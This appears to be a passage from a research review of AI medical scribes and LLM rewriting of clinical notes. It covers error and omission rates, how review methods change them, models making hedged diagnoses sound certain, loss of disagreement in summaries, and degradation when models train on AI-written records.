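The products in Anderson and colleagues' test often made different mistakes. All five correctly recorded 35.8% of the facts and all five got 4.3% wrong, which leaves about 60% that some products recorded correctly and others did not. A single model can also vary this much between runs. When Kernberg and colleagues ran each transcript through ChatGPT-4 three times, only 52.9% of the facts were correct every time. This variation makes it hard for doctors to learn where to look for errors. Software could make use of it by comparing two drafts of the same visit and marking where they disagree. Neither study tried this, and it would not help with facts that every draft lost.

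An omission can also mislead a reader about what the doctor did. A cardiologist in Brunner and colleagues' simulation had asked a patient about illicit drugs, but the draft did not mention it. The cardiologist said, "if it's not there, sometimes you assume you didn't ask". A gastroenterologist in the same study, however, expected a scribe to record questions the doctor had asked but would have forgotten to write down. Both effects are plausible, given how much doctors leave out of their own notes.

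Before Ontario recommended 20 AI scribes to its doctors in 2024, evaluators tested each one on simulated visits. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* reports that the province's auditor general later found errors in the results. Nine of the 20 scribes had invented clinical information, 12 had recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and 17 had missed important details about mental health in at least one test. These counts show how many products made each error at least once, not how often they made it. The auditor also criticized the way the province tested and bought the software, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026).

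The software in all these earlier tests is now old. Anderson and colleagues finished testing in February 2025, and the models behind most scribes have improved much since then. The 2026 audit shows that newer products still make serious errors, but it counted errors so differently that comparing these studies cannot show whether the error rate has fallen.

### Why published error rates differ

Fox and colleagues measured how much their result depended on the strictness of the review. They had Claude Opus 5 review the 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes again, with a more lenient instruction to accept any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The notes, transcripts and model settings stayed the same.

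| Review | Candidates accepted | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict instruction | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models and the third, strict instruction | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient instruction | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing only the instruction, from strict to lenient, raised the share of candidate errors the model accepted from 9.3% to 79.0%. Under the lenient instruction, the model accepted every error that had survived the strict review, plus 889 more. Almost every draft therefore contained something a careful reader might change, and roughly a quarter contained something hard to defend. Neither figure is the true error rate, because people can reasonably disagree about what counts as an error. Even with the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 did.

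Strict review removed some types of candidate error more than others. About 32% of those in doses and measurements remained afterwards, compared with 6.1% of omissions and 4.5% of cases where a plan was written as done or a possibility as definite. A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript, but whether a note should have mentioned a detail is a matter of judgement, and the models had instructions to reject anything debatable. The 31.3% figure therefore probably understates missing anomalies and false certainty, which is a serious limitation for anyone interested in those errors.

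The models also rejected an omission if the missing fact appeared anywhere else in the note. GPT-5.5, one of the two models that had reviewed the candidates, re-read 40 of the rejected omissions and attributed ten of the rejections to this rule. The rule is sensible if the reader goes through the whole note, but a doctor who looks only under "Allergies" would miss an allergy that the draft mentions in the middle of the history.

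The earlier tests searched for errors in ways that favoured omissions, as this comparison shows.

| Test | How the researchers found errors | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Kernberg and colleagues | Raters compared notes with a checklist of expected facts | 86.3% |
| Anderson and colleagues | Raters compared notes with a checklist of expected facts | 76.3% |
| Biro and colleagues | Residents checked drafts of visits they had just read aloud | 83% and 54% |
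| Fox and colleagues | One model proposed errors, then it and a second model tried to refute them | 23.1% |

When notes are scored against a checklist, every absent fact counts as an error, whether or not a doctor would have written it down. Kernberg and colleagues, who used a checklist, counted an average of 23.6 errors per case, while Biro and colleagues' residents, who had none, found 2.9 per draft. The product also matters, as the two scribes differed by 29 percentage points in the same residents' reviews. But Fox and colleagues calculate that if omissions had survived their review as often as inventions did, omissions would have been their largest group of errors as well. They found an omission in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% in the Davis pilot.

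Error rates look much lower when researchers count sentences. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors annotate 12,999 sentences from notes that language models had written. The doctors found inventions in 1.47% of the sentences in the notes, and omissions affecting 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. If a note has 20 sentences and the inventions fall at random, about one note in four contains at least one. The omission rate is low partly because much of what people say in a consultation does not belong in a note. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, a vendor, and a rate per sentence makes a product look better than a rate per note.

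These differences matter in England because NHS guidance requires health services to obtain a supplier's rate of errors and omissions before adopting a scribe. The guidance does not specify how to calculate that rate, so a supplier could report a low one just by choosing a lenient definition of an acceptable note. A hospital comparing two products would have to test both on the same consultations with the same reviewers.

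### Companions, dialects and interpreters

*Three Ambient Listening Systems in Simulated Dutch-Language Multispeaker and Multidialect Clinical Encounters* (Hoekman, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) tested three scribes on ten scripted visits recorded at a hospital in Groningen. Two were ordinary consultations. The others were made more difficult by a companion who joined in, a nurse who interrupted, a patient who kept digressing, or a patient who spoke the regional dialect. Eight clinicians scored the scribes' drafts against a reference summary.

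| Type of visit | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Evasive patient | 4.18 |
| Interruption by a nurse | 4.14 |
| Companion taking part | 4.09 |
| Ordinary visit | 3.98 |
| Patient speaking dialect | 3.77 |

The evasive patients' visits scored highest and the ordinary patients' visits second lowest. The differences are small compared with the variation within each type, and Hoekman and colleagues did not test whether they could be due to chance. The software does seem able to pick out the medical content from a rambling conversation.

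The scoring could not show whether the drafts kept a dissenting detail. The visits with a companion, an evasive patient or a dialect speaker had the same underlying medical content as the ordinary visit, and the reference summaries followed the same structure, so a draft would probably have gained nothing by recording that the companion disagreed with the patient. The clinicians also marked drafts down for including irrelevant remarks, such as one about belonging to a football club. That was reasonable, but a concise summary would also leave out that a patient changed the subject whenever the doctor asked about alcohol, which is useful for the doctor to know.

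The drafts lost qualifications that affect care. One recorded chemotherapy but omitted that it depended on the scan and the surgeon's findings, and another shortened "follow-up in 6 weeks" to "follow-up". A third put a tumour in the cecum instead of the sigmoid colon, at the other end of the large bowel. The reviewers found no invented details, whereas the 2026 audit did. One possible reason is that most of the scripts included information for every heading, so the software had fewer gaps to fill. The recordings also came from a soundproof room, and the products were the versions available in December 2024.

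Interpreters add another stage at which a detail can change. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) describes simulated visits between English-speaking clinicians and Spanish-speaking patients, with deliberate mistakes in the interpreter's lines. More than half of the mistakes reached the notes of two scribes, and mistakes in translating the patient got through more often than mistakes in translating the clinician. A bilingual reviewer could find the discrepancy in a recording, which contains both the patient's words and the wrong translation, but not in an English note that followed the interpreter. A doctor who speaks no Spanish would probably have written down the same mistake, so this loss is not specific to AI.

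### Comparisons with human note-takers

Fox and colleagues did not test human-written notes alongside the scribes' drafts, so their audit cannot show whether a draft contains more errors than the note it would replace. Few studies can show this, and the main one that can is a VHA test published in April 2026. According to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI scribes and 18 physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers wrote notes from recordings of five simulated primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing which were AI-written.

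The human notes scored higher on average in all five cases. The Hospitalist reports that the largest gap was for a patient with acute low back pain, where human notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and AI notes 20.3. Human notes also scored higher on all ten aspects of quality, including accuracy and the absence of invented details. The gaps were wider when the recording had background noise or the speakers wore masks.

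This comparison is fairer than most because the people and the software worked from the same recordings. But the conditions differed from those in a clinic in ways that could favour either side. The human note-takers did not have to run the consultation while taking notes, or write it up from memory after a dozen others. But they couldn't see the patient, which is a doctor's main advantage over an AI scribe. The averages may also hide one or two very good products, because the researchers' contracts prevented them from reporting on individual vendors.

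The ratings of human-written notes at the Veterans clinics showed that a note can score high and still be inaccurate. The rating scale can also be unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite a study of 220 emergency department notes in which two raters' scores were almost uncorrelated. The VHA researchers reduced this problem by having six people rate each note.

Taylor Anderson, who led the test of five platforms, points out in The Hospitalist that the VHA test left out the most common situation, in which a clinician edits the AI draft before signing it. A fair trial would compare that edited note with one the same clinician wrote unaided. Careful editing could close much of the gap.

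In a vendor's own study, Fox and colleagues also report more inventions in AI notes. Reviewers found them in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physician-written notes for the same visits. All the authors had ties to the vendor, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain a result that favours the physicians. Fox and colleagues suspect that the standard was too strict, because it flagged a fifth of the physicians' notes. But that rate is plausible, given how many unsupported statements other researchers have found in human-written notes.

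## Experiments on whether rewriting preserves uncertainty and disagreement

Comparing a whole note with a recording is a poor way to count lost hedges, because reviewers disagree about which details the note needed. In two experiments from 2026, researchers avoided much of this problem by having language models rewrite finished medical text and measuring whether particular statements became more or less certain.

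Because the models worked from text, the results apply most directly to later stages of a record, such as discharge summaries, chart summaries and letters to patients. An AI scribe works from speech, which is messier, so its rates could be quite different.

### Hedges in summaries and patient letters

In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) collected 1,200 discharge summaries, radiology reports and pathology reports. A program searched them for phrases that show how sure the writer was, called cues, and linked each cue to its target, the condition it described. In "possible pneumonia", the cue is "possible" and the target is "pneumonia". The program found 9,184 pairs and sorted them into five levels of certainty.

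| Level | Typical cues | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly absent | "no", "denies", "negative for" | 3,233 |
| Probably present | "likely", "consistent with" | 2,147 |
| Possibly present | "may represent", "cannot exclude" | 2,631 |
| Undetermined | "unclear", "indeterminate" | 467 |
| Only something to check | "rule out", "evaluate for" | 706 |

Three models (OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5) turned each document into a short handover summary for another clinician and, separately, into plain language for the patient. The researchers then searched each output for the targets and checked how certain the wording was.

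If S is the set of all pairs in the source and S₊ is the set of pairs whose target still appears in the output, the three main measures are:

- target retention = |S₊| / |S|
- uncertainty retention = pairs in S₊ that keep their original level / |S₊|
- certainty assertion = pairs in S₊ that have lost their cue and become flat statements / |S₊|

Two further measures count partial moves towards certainty and moves towards doubt. Both kinds of move were uncommon. The table gives the range across the three models. The "guarded" prompt told the model to use only the source and not to make hedged statements definite.

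| Task and prompt | Targets retained | Original level kept, of those retained | Flat assertions, of those retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician summary, plain prompt | 50–55% | 43–46% | 38–42% |
| Clinician summary, guarded prompt | 59–68% | 56–63% | 24–29% |
| Patient version, plain prompt | 33–48% | 34–39% | 43–45% |
| Patient version, guarded prompt | 37–51% | 43–48% | 34–40% |

The last two columns exclude omitted targets, though omission was often the most common outcome. For every 100 pairs in the source, Gemini's plain summaries dropped 50, kept 23 at their original level and turned 19 into flat assertions. A summary has to drop something, and many of the missing items were probably negatives such as "no fever" that the next clinician could do without. But leaving out a possible diagnosis is as unhelpful to a later reviewer as stating it as certain.

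The models seem able to recognize hedges even though they fail to keep them. When Du and colleagues showed Gemini 500 of the pairs one at a time and asked for the level, it was correct 78.4% of the time. It was nearly perfect on absent conditions and weakest on "possible" ones, which it tended to confuse with neighbouring levels.

### Changes in expressed certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, compared whole sentences instead of searching for listed words. They suppose that every text x expresses some degree of certainty c(x) between 0 and 1. For a source and its rewrite, the change is

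δ = c(rewrite) − c(source).

Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites with a nonzero δ. A positive δ means the rewrite sounds more certain than its source.

The researchers could not measure c(x) directly from a sentence, so they had a model, GPT-5.4 mini, judge the difference between the two versions. They did not tell it which version was the original, and it chose from five answers ranging from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". They ran each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and counted no change if the two answers picked different versions.

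People do not agree very well on this question either. When 129 online participants judged 240 pairs, their agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's answers correlated with the group's average opinion at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical participant, so the model is a reasonable substitute for one of these participants. But the pairs came from scientific findings and the participants were graduates of any subject, so the check does not show that the model's answers about radiology reports would match a radiologist's.

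The medical test used 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because a classifier had rated them uncertain. The instruction was only to paraphrase each sentence.

| Model | Sentences with any change in certainty | Sentences that became more certain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.8% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.0% | 16.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.1% | 19.9% |
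| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.4% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.3% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 18.6% | 15.5% |

Two open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, changed 31.1% and 38.3% of the sentences. Larger models from the same company were not consistently better. GPT-5.4 mini had the lowest rate, but it was also the judge, so the result could reflect bias towards its own rewrites. An older classifier unconnected to the GPT models ranked the models in the same order, so bias is probably not the reason. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the table, and their rates may be lower.

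Most changes made the text sound more certain. Across two tasks, paraphrasing a sentence and simplifying it for a patient, four of the five basic models raised certainty 1.5 to 3 times as often as they lowered it. Llama lowered it more often than it raised it. Some bias towards certainty would be unavoidable if the source sentences were mostly tentative, because a very tentative sentence can hardly become more so. To check for this effect, Belem and colleagues compared equally large groups of the most and least certain sentences. The models raised the certainty of 25–30% of the least certain sentences and, apart from Llama, lowered it in fewer than 16% of the most certain ones.

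These rates include slight changes that a clinician might not notice. When scientific findings were rewritten as news in a separate task, 44–75% of sentences changed in certainty, but only 4–16% changed clearly. The direction of the bias is better supported than its size. The older classifier found fewer changes in the radiology paraphrases, between 4% and 13%, but nearly all of them were towards certainty. Its lower figures are not necessarily more accurate, because it matched human judgments less well than GPT-5.4 mini did.

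### Rewriting the same sentence five times

A statement in a medical record may go through several rewrites, for example as it moves from a draft note to a discharge summary and then to a referral letter. Belem and colleagues imitated this by having each model paraphrase a sentence and then its own output, for five rewrites in total. They compared every version with the original.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the radiology sentences more certain after one rewrite and 40% after five. Other models also made sentences more certain over repeated rewrites, while the share that became less certain hardly changed. For example, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and eventually "are present". Someone who compared each version only with the previous one might have accepted every change.

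In the scientific sentences, by contrast, most of the change happened in the first rewrite. The radiology sources contained about three times as many hedges per hundred words. This plausibly left more hedges to remove in later rounds, but the researchers did not test that explanation separately.

Doubt would probably disappear more slowly from a real chart than it did in the experiment, where nobody corrected the text between rounds. A hospital's software can also often go back to the original report. But a chart accumulates AI summaries, which later software reads along with the other entries.

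Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, studied this second problem with records of 300 hospital admissions from before the era of language models. They inserted AI summaries of the earlier notes and had other models write an account of the hospital stay. When the summaries made up half of the record, accuracy ratings were 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than when they added the same amount of copied human text. This modest loss was about half the ordinary variation between two runs of the same model. AI paraphrases of copied notes did no comparable harm, which suggests that the loss came from the selection of content in the summaries rather than their wording.

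### Why one study found 40% and another 2–5%

Belem and colleagues also had models rewrite the complete findings sections of 800 chest X-ray reports. Only 2–5% of the sentences changed in certainty. In the other study, 38–45% of retained items became flat assertions, but the two experiments measured rather different things.

| | Du and colleagues | Belem and colleagues, whole reports |
|---|---|---|
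| Text | Six kinds of hospital document, 572 words on average | Findings sections, typically about six sentences |
| Task | Summarize for a clinician or rewrite for a patient | Paraphrase at similar length or explain each finding to a patient |
| What counts as one item | A cue and its target, if the target survives | Any sentence that has a counterpart in the rewrite |
| Method of judging certainty | Lists of cues | A language model |

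Much of the gap probably comes from which sentences were tested. Suppose a report has six sentences and only one of them is hedged. If a model makes that sentence more certain in 30% of reports, it changes only 5% of all sentences. On this assumption, the 25–30% rate for the least certain single sentences corresponds to about 4–5% of sentences in whole reports.

The observed rate of increases was even lower, at 1.4–3.3%, although every report had at least one uncertain sentence. Models may preserve uncertainty better when given the surrounding text. The judge may also have missed some changes, since Belem and colleagues tested its whole-report version on only 160 artificial pairs, which they had also used to improve its instructions.

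The 38–45% figure may well be too high. More than a third of the pairs in that study are plain negations such as "no pneumonia", which express no doubt. The published list has only nine phrases for absence. If a patient's version said "you do not have pneumonia", a literal search would find "pneumonia" but none of the nine phrases, and could count a correct sentence as a flat assertion that the patient has pneumonia. The full list of hedges includes "may be" but not "may have", and it puts "possible" under two different levels.

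Du and colleagues do not report results by level, so readers cannot tell how often this happened. If negations made up the same share of the retained pairs and the search had miscounted all of them, they would account for most of the flat assertions. This is an extreme case, because "no" is on the list and clinicians' summaries use it constantly. The original labels also contain mistakes, as two reviewers with medical backgrounds judged 82% of a sample correct. The reported outcomes do not account for 7–16% of the retained pairs.

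The researchers used word lists to identify hedges because labelling them with a language model would have made the test rely on the same kind of software it was examining. But a list misses hedges phrased in words that nobody thought to include, and patient-friendly rewrites contain many such words.

A second part of the study by Liu and colleagues supports a lower rate of hardening. The researchers planted a diagnosis that did not appear in the patient's record and asked six models to summarize the stay. They always worded the diagnosis as an unconfirmed possibility and told the models to hedge findings as the notes did. Depending on the model and the type of diagnosis, between 2.5% and 31% of the summaries mentioned the planted condition. Nearly all of these still called it possible. In any comparison, at most 0.6% of the summaries, or about one case, stated it as confirmed. A clinician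 checked 24 pairs of summaries and found that ten planted diagnoses had carried over and none had hardened.

Planted diagnoses are an easier test in one respect, because nothing else in the record supported them and a model had little reason to treat them as established. A real suspicion usually has evidence around it. In the chest-pain example, the sofa, the sore ribs and the doctor's own opinion all point to a muscle strain, so a summary could easily drop the "probably". Together, the results suggest that models turn tentative claims into definite ones often enough to matter when the prompt doesn't mention doubt, but they do not establish a general rate, and the 40% figure should not be used as one.

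The planted diagnoses also show why summaries shouldn't preserve every hedge. Of the ten that carried over, the clinician judged seven to be unsupported and thought that five of these would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. Most summaries correctly dropped the planted condition. However, an unsupported guess and an early, correct suspicion can look the same in writing.

A hospital would not detect either problem from ordinary quality scores. The overall scores in Liu and colleagues' study barely changed when a summary contained a planted diagnosis. Du and colleagues found that a standard measure of similarity in meaning stayed between 82% and 86% whether or not the prompt included an instruction to preserve doubt.

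### What a better prompt can do

In the study by Du and colleagues, the guarded prompt raised the share of retained items that kept their original level by 7 to 19 percentage points across all three models and both tasks. The highest share was still only 63%, though some of the remaining 37% may be harmless rewording, given the weaknesses of the word lists.

That prompt asked the model not to remove hedges and also to keep the original level of detail "as closely as possible", and the models then retained more targets as well. Some of the improvement may therefore come from summaries that stayed closer to the source, which might not suit a clinician who wants a short handover.

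Belem and colleagues added their instructions one at a time, which makes the effect of each clearer, but they tested them only on scientific text. The first instruction was to preserve the meaning, the second was not to invent anything, and the third was to preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, the share of sentences whose certainty changed fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewrites.

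The first two instructions reduced the number of changes but left the bias towards certainty in place. The third roughly removed the bias, making increases and decreases in certainty about equally common. This would help someone who studies thousands of records and cares about the average. It does much less for an individual patient, because a chart that overstates the certainty of a diagnosis is still wrong even if another patient's chart understates it.

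The wording of the prompts may also explain why most models changed fewer sentences when they simplified radiology findings for patients than when they paraphrased them, even though simplifying seems more drastic. Only the simplification prompt included instructions to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretation.

A stronger remedy would be to compare each rewrite with its source and reject any version that changes the level of certainty. Belem and colleagues suggest this but did not try it. Software could also quote hedged statements word for word, which would make the summary less elegant but the doctor's doubt much harder to lose. Clinicians who edit a draft can also restore a missing hedge if they notice the omission.

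### Why models make statements more certain

Shortening explains at most part of why rewrites sound more certain than the originals. A model that shortens a sentence will tend to make it firmer, because hedges take up space. "Pneumonia" is shorter than "findings that may represent pneumonia", for example. Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites of scientific findings were more likely to sound certain. But when they looked only at news rewrites within one word of the original length, several models still raised the certainty in about half of them.

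Random word choice does not explain the distortion well either. Language models normally pick each word with some randomness. When the researchers turned this off for the scientific tasks, distortion increased, mostly towards greater certainty. Du and colleagues ran their models without randomness, which may have contributed slightly to their higher figures.

Belem and colleagues also tested whether models strengthen claims that they treat as true from their training. They asked the models about the scientific claims separately and found almost no relationship between a model's agreement with a claim and the change in certainty. Copying journalism doesn't fully explain the bias either. The bias also appeared in medical paraphrases, and human-written news versions of the same findings differed in certainty from the originals 23.9% of the time, compared with 44–75% for the models. The comparison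 with human writers is rough because they had different instructions and sometimes more information.

The remaining explanations are harder to test. Models may have learned from text in which writers had already removed the hedges. Companies also train models on people's ratings of their answers, and earlier research on question answering found that raters gave lower scores to answers that expressed uncertainty. This preference could plausibly carry over to rewriting, but neither experiment shows that it does.

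A bigger gap is that neither experiment asked clinicians to do the same medical rewriting tasks. Doctors also make tentative statements sound more certain, as the audit of human-written reference notes showed. We won't know whether a model's summary removes more uncertainty than a junior doctor's until a study gives doctors and models the same reports and instructions.

### Summaries of people who disagree

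Unlike a hedge, which records one writer's doubt, a disagreement involves at least two people, so a summary can lose it without altering any single statement. In the chest-pain example, a summary could report the man's account perfectly and leave out his wife's. Most research on this problem comes from outside medicine.

*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) used film reviews. For about 40% of the films, critics directly contradicted each other on at least one aspect, such as the plot or the acting. When models had to reconcile the reviews as they wrote, some, including GPT-5, described the disagreement reasonably well, but others did much worse.

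The researchers got more consistent results by dealing with the disagreement before any writing began. They had a model list each critic's verdict on each aspect. A program then calculated the overall position with the smallest total distance from the critics' verdicts, and a language model put that position into prose. With this method, weaker models performed nearly as well as stronger ones.

Only the first of these steps would suit a medical record. A "mixed" verdict on a film's script helps someone choose what to watch, but there is no sensible midpoint between removing a catheter and leaving it in. A safety reviewer also needs to know who held which view, which would be lost in the calculated compromise but kept in a list that records each person's statement separately.

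*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how 18 models summarized 3,000 opinions that people in the US had written about ten public questions. The summaries systematically under-represented minority views. To score the summaries, the researchers trained a small model on 3,600 judgements from people who had written their own opinion and then rated how well a summary represented it. The model's scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's judgements, so they are a fairly rough guide. The correlation for the best general-purpose model was only about 0.20, which is a reason for caution about using language models to judge whether a summary is fair.

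If software gives more weight to views that appear more often, the wife's account in the chest-pain example would count for little. She made one remark, while her husband told a different story, the doctor agreed with him, and later notes may repeat the diagnosis many times. But public opinions and film reviews are poor substitutes for a medical chart, where one test result can rightly outweigh ten earlier guesses. There is very little direct evidence on how models summarize contradictory medical notes. Researchers could test this much as Liu and colleagues tested planted diagnoses, by inserting a contradiction into a record and counting how many summaries mention both sides.

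### Models trained on AI-written records

Developers also train medical AI on hospital records, so information lost from today's notes could affect future software. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) simulated an extreme version of this in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. They trained a model on real records and had it write artificial ones. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model only on the artificial records, had that copy write new ones, and continued for four generations.

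Rare findings are especially likely to disappear when each model is trained on reports written by the previous one. Suppose 16 of every 1,000 real reports mention a fracture, and each model mentions fractures half as often as its training data does. The next four sets of reports will mention fractures in 8, 4, 2 and 1 of every 1,000 reports. Once a set contains no mention of fractures, later models have no examples to learn from.

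In the experiment, the researchers found no mention of masses, nodules or fractures in a sample of artificial radiology reports from the fourth generation. Vocabulary fell from 12,078 different words to about 200. Another model wrote reports from real chest X-rays, but learned its wording from the previous generation's reports. The rate of false reassurance, meaning reports of "no acute findings" when the patient had a serious abnormality, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The rate of invented findings stayed at around 20%, so the increased danger came from omitted findings.

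These numbers do not predict what would happen in hospitals. The main text experiments used GPT-2, a very small model from 2019, and even the larger models in the study were far weaker than current ones. Two doctors who edited its discharge summaries had to change 57% of the text in the first set, before the loop had degraded the output. The results for a collapsed lung also conflict, since detection fell from 82% to 30% in one analysis, but in another the model reported the condition in 95% of images. The disappearance of rare findings makes sense in theory and fits the other text results, but the exact diagnostic rates deserve little weight.

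Real records also keep receiving new observations, test results and corrections from people. A study by He and colleagues partly tested the effect of this by mixing real reports into each round of training. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting real text. Perplexity rose from about 5 to 212 when all the training reports were artificial, but only to 8.2 when a quarter were real and to 6.2 when three-quarters were. Adding more artificial reports instead made perplexity worse.

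A quarter was not enough to restore variety, because the models' reports remained extremely repetitive. Selecting the artificial reports that most resembled real ones, and the real reports that were most unusual, roughly doubled the vocabulary but left it very small. A developer can control the mix of real and artificial reports only if the record shows which text AI wrote. He and colleagues therefore recommend permanent labels on AI-written content in the EHR.

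## Studies of AI-drafted notes in everyday care

Some hospitals already store AI-written drafts separately from the notes clinicians sign. The electronic health record at the University of California, Irvine, keeps both versions, and researchers there have used tens of thousands of real notes to see what clinicians change. Software can compare the wording of that many notes without anyone listening to a visit, but checking whether a draft is true requires a recording or someone who was in the room. Most studies of AI scribes in everyday use have relied on the clinicians' own judgement.

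### Hedges that clinicians add and remove

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared 62,811 note sections, such as the history or the assessment and plan, as drafted by two commercial AI scribes and as signed by clinicians. A program matched similar sentences in the two versions. If the matched sentences differed, it treated the signed one as a rewording and searched the changed words for 536 listed terms, mostly hedges. If a clinician changed "has viral infection" to "likely has viral infection", for example, the program recorded a new hedge.

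| Hedges in the reworded text | Sections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None before or after editing | 52,920 | 84.3% |
| Only after editing | 4,803 | 7.6% |
| Only before editing | 3,135 | 5.0% |
| Before and after editing | 1,953 | 3.1% |

The researchers also scored the direction of the edits and found that 3,440 sections became less certain and 2,516 became more certain. This is the pattern one would expect if clinicians were correcting overconfident drafts.

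Some of the difference may reflect longer text. In the 9,891 sections with a hedge before or after editing, the average length of the reworded passages grew by 55%, from 12.75 words to 19.80. The number of hedges grew by 49%, from 6,990 to 10,381, so hedges were no denser after editing. The list includes "or" and "if", which can appear in almost any added detail, and it has 386 terms for doubt but 46 for certainty. A clinician who added detail without feeling less sure could therefore have made the text look more doubtful.

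Individual word swaps are better evidence. The most common, "likely" to "possibly", happened 71 times, and clinicians changed "likely" to "possible" another 20 times. The reverse swaps are not among the ten most common, so neither happened more than 19 times. The direction scores probably didn't reflect these changes, because every doubt word had the same value. But about 90 swaps in nearly 63,000 sections are too few to support a large claim.

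In 84% of sections, the reworded text contained no hedge, but some of these sections may still have expressed doubt incorrectly. Some drafts needed no correction, and some clinicians presumably overlooked a missing hedge. Clinicians reworded only about four words per section on average. They also dropped 216,199 whole sentences and wrote 165,939 new ones, but reworded only 52,542. The new sentences contained 77,981 hedges, more than seven times as many as the reworded passages. Zhou and colleagues did not compare these with the hedges in the dropped sentences, so their main result covers only a small part of what clinicians changed.

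### Why clinicians add doubt

A draft might say "angina" where the signed note says "possible angina". If the doctor said "possible" during the visit, the draft left out the doctor's uncertainty. But if the doctor told the patient "you have angina" and became less certain after reading an old ECG, the draft reported the conversation correctly. Zhou and colleagues could not tell these cases apart because they did not compare the notes with recordings.

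Interviews at the same health system support both explanations. For *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians who used an AI scribe. Some reported that it hardened their own tentative statements into definite ones. One said, "I say 'possibly this'… and the AI writes it as if it's definitive". Another had noticed that the software recorded a diagnosis as confirmed unless the clinician said aloud that the tests were meant to confirm it.

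Other clinicians hedged for their own protection. One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", in case the diagnosis turned out differently. If that clinician had told the patient it wasn't lupus, a draft saying so would match the recording better than the signed note would. A safety reviewer reading the signed note could also mistake a hedge written for legal reasons for real doubt.

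The interviewers showed the clinicians examples of edits, including changes in certainty, so the interviews cannot establish how often clinicians would have raised such changes unprompted. An earlier content analysis suggests that these edits are uncommon. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) classified 713 edits in 200 notes. Only 29 edits (4.1%) changed how certain a statement was, while 40.0% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30.3% symptoms and 27.3% medicines. A busy clinician may well correct a dose, which is more urgent, and leave out a missing "probably".

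### Which details clinicians have to restore

In the interviews, clinicians also described losses that a count of hedges would miss. They said that drafts could compress a step-by-step account of symptoms into a vague summary, or keep the first version of a patient's story after the patient had corrected it. A psychiatry clinician found the assessments "severely lacking" because psychiatric work depends on inferring what patients mean from what they say.

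Drafts also confused who had said something or whom it was about. One recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's. In another visit, a nurse came in to discuss chemotherapy orders for a different patient, and the draft included that conversation. A third draft presented the clinician's diagnosis "as if the patient said it". That mistake could hide a disagreement, because a later reader would think the patient had come in with the same view as the clinician.

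Clinicians often added negative findings that the draft had omitted, such as symptoms they had asked about and the patient had denied. These findings help a safety reviewer see which alternative diagnoses the doctor considered. However, a clinician working from memory could also record that the patient denied a symptom nobody had asked about. Observers in the two emergency departments found such entries in notes written before AI.

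### Physicians who graded their own drafts

In the pilot at the University of California, Davis, 31 volunteer physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024 and themselves graded 356 of the drafts. They reported omissions in 18% of these drafts, inventions in 11.5%, and accidental inclusions, which are details from the conversation that the scribe recorded wrongly or attributed to the wrong person, in 9.3%.

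The physicians rated each error from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk of harm if uncorrected). Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had an error rated 4 or 5. One of these errors was a false statement that the patient had diabetes. Another draft left out the patient's account of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medicine. Weight loss and fatigue are vague symptoms that can be early signs of serious disease, so someone investigating a late diagnosis would look for them.

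The published version of *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that 94.7% of 356 drafts were "free from significant errors", while the preprint's abstract gives the figure as "over 80%" for the same drafts. The detailed results show that 94.7% is the share with no serious error, meaning one rated 4 or 5. Only 68% had no quality concerns at all. The preprint's abstract does not define "significant", but its figure may refer to omissions alone, since 82% of drafts had none. The abstract also reports serious errors in 2.5% of drafts, which matches the share with a serious invention.

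Even the 68% is slightly too high, because the results count a severity of 0 as "no concerns". One mistake rated 0 was advice on substance abuse that the clinician had never given. The physician saw little risk in it, but a later reviewer could wrongly conclude that someone had warned the patient.

If the graded drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 had a serious error before editing. The pilot did not measure how many of those errors remained in the signed notes.

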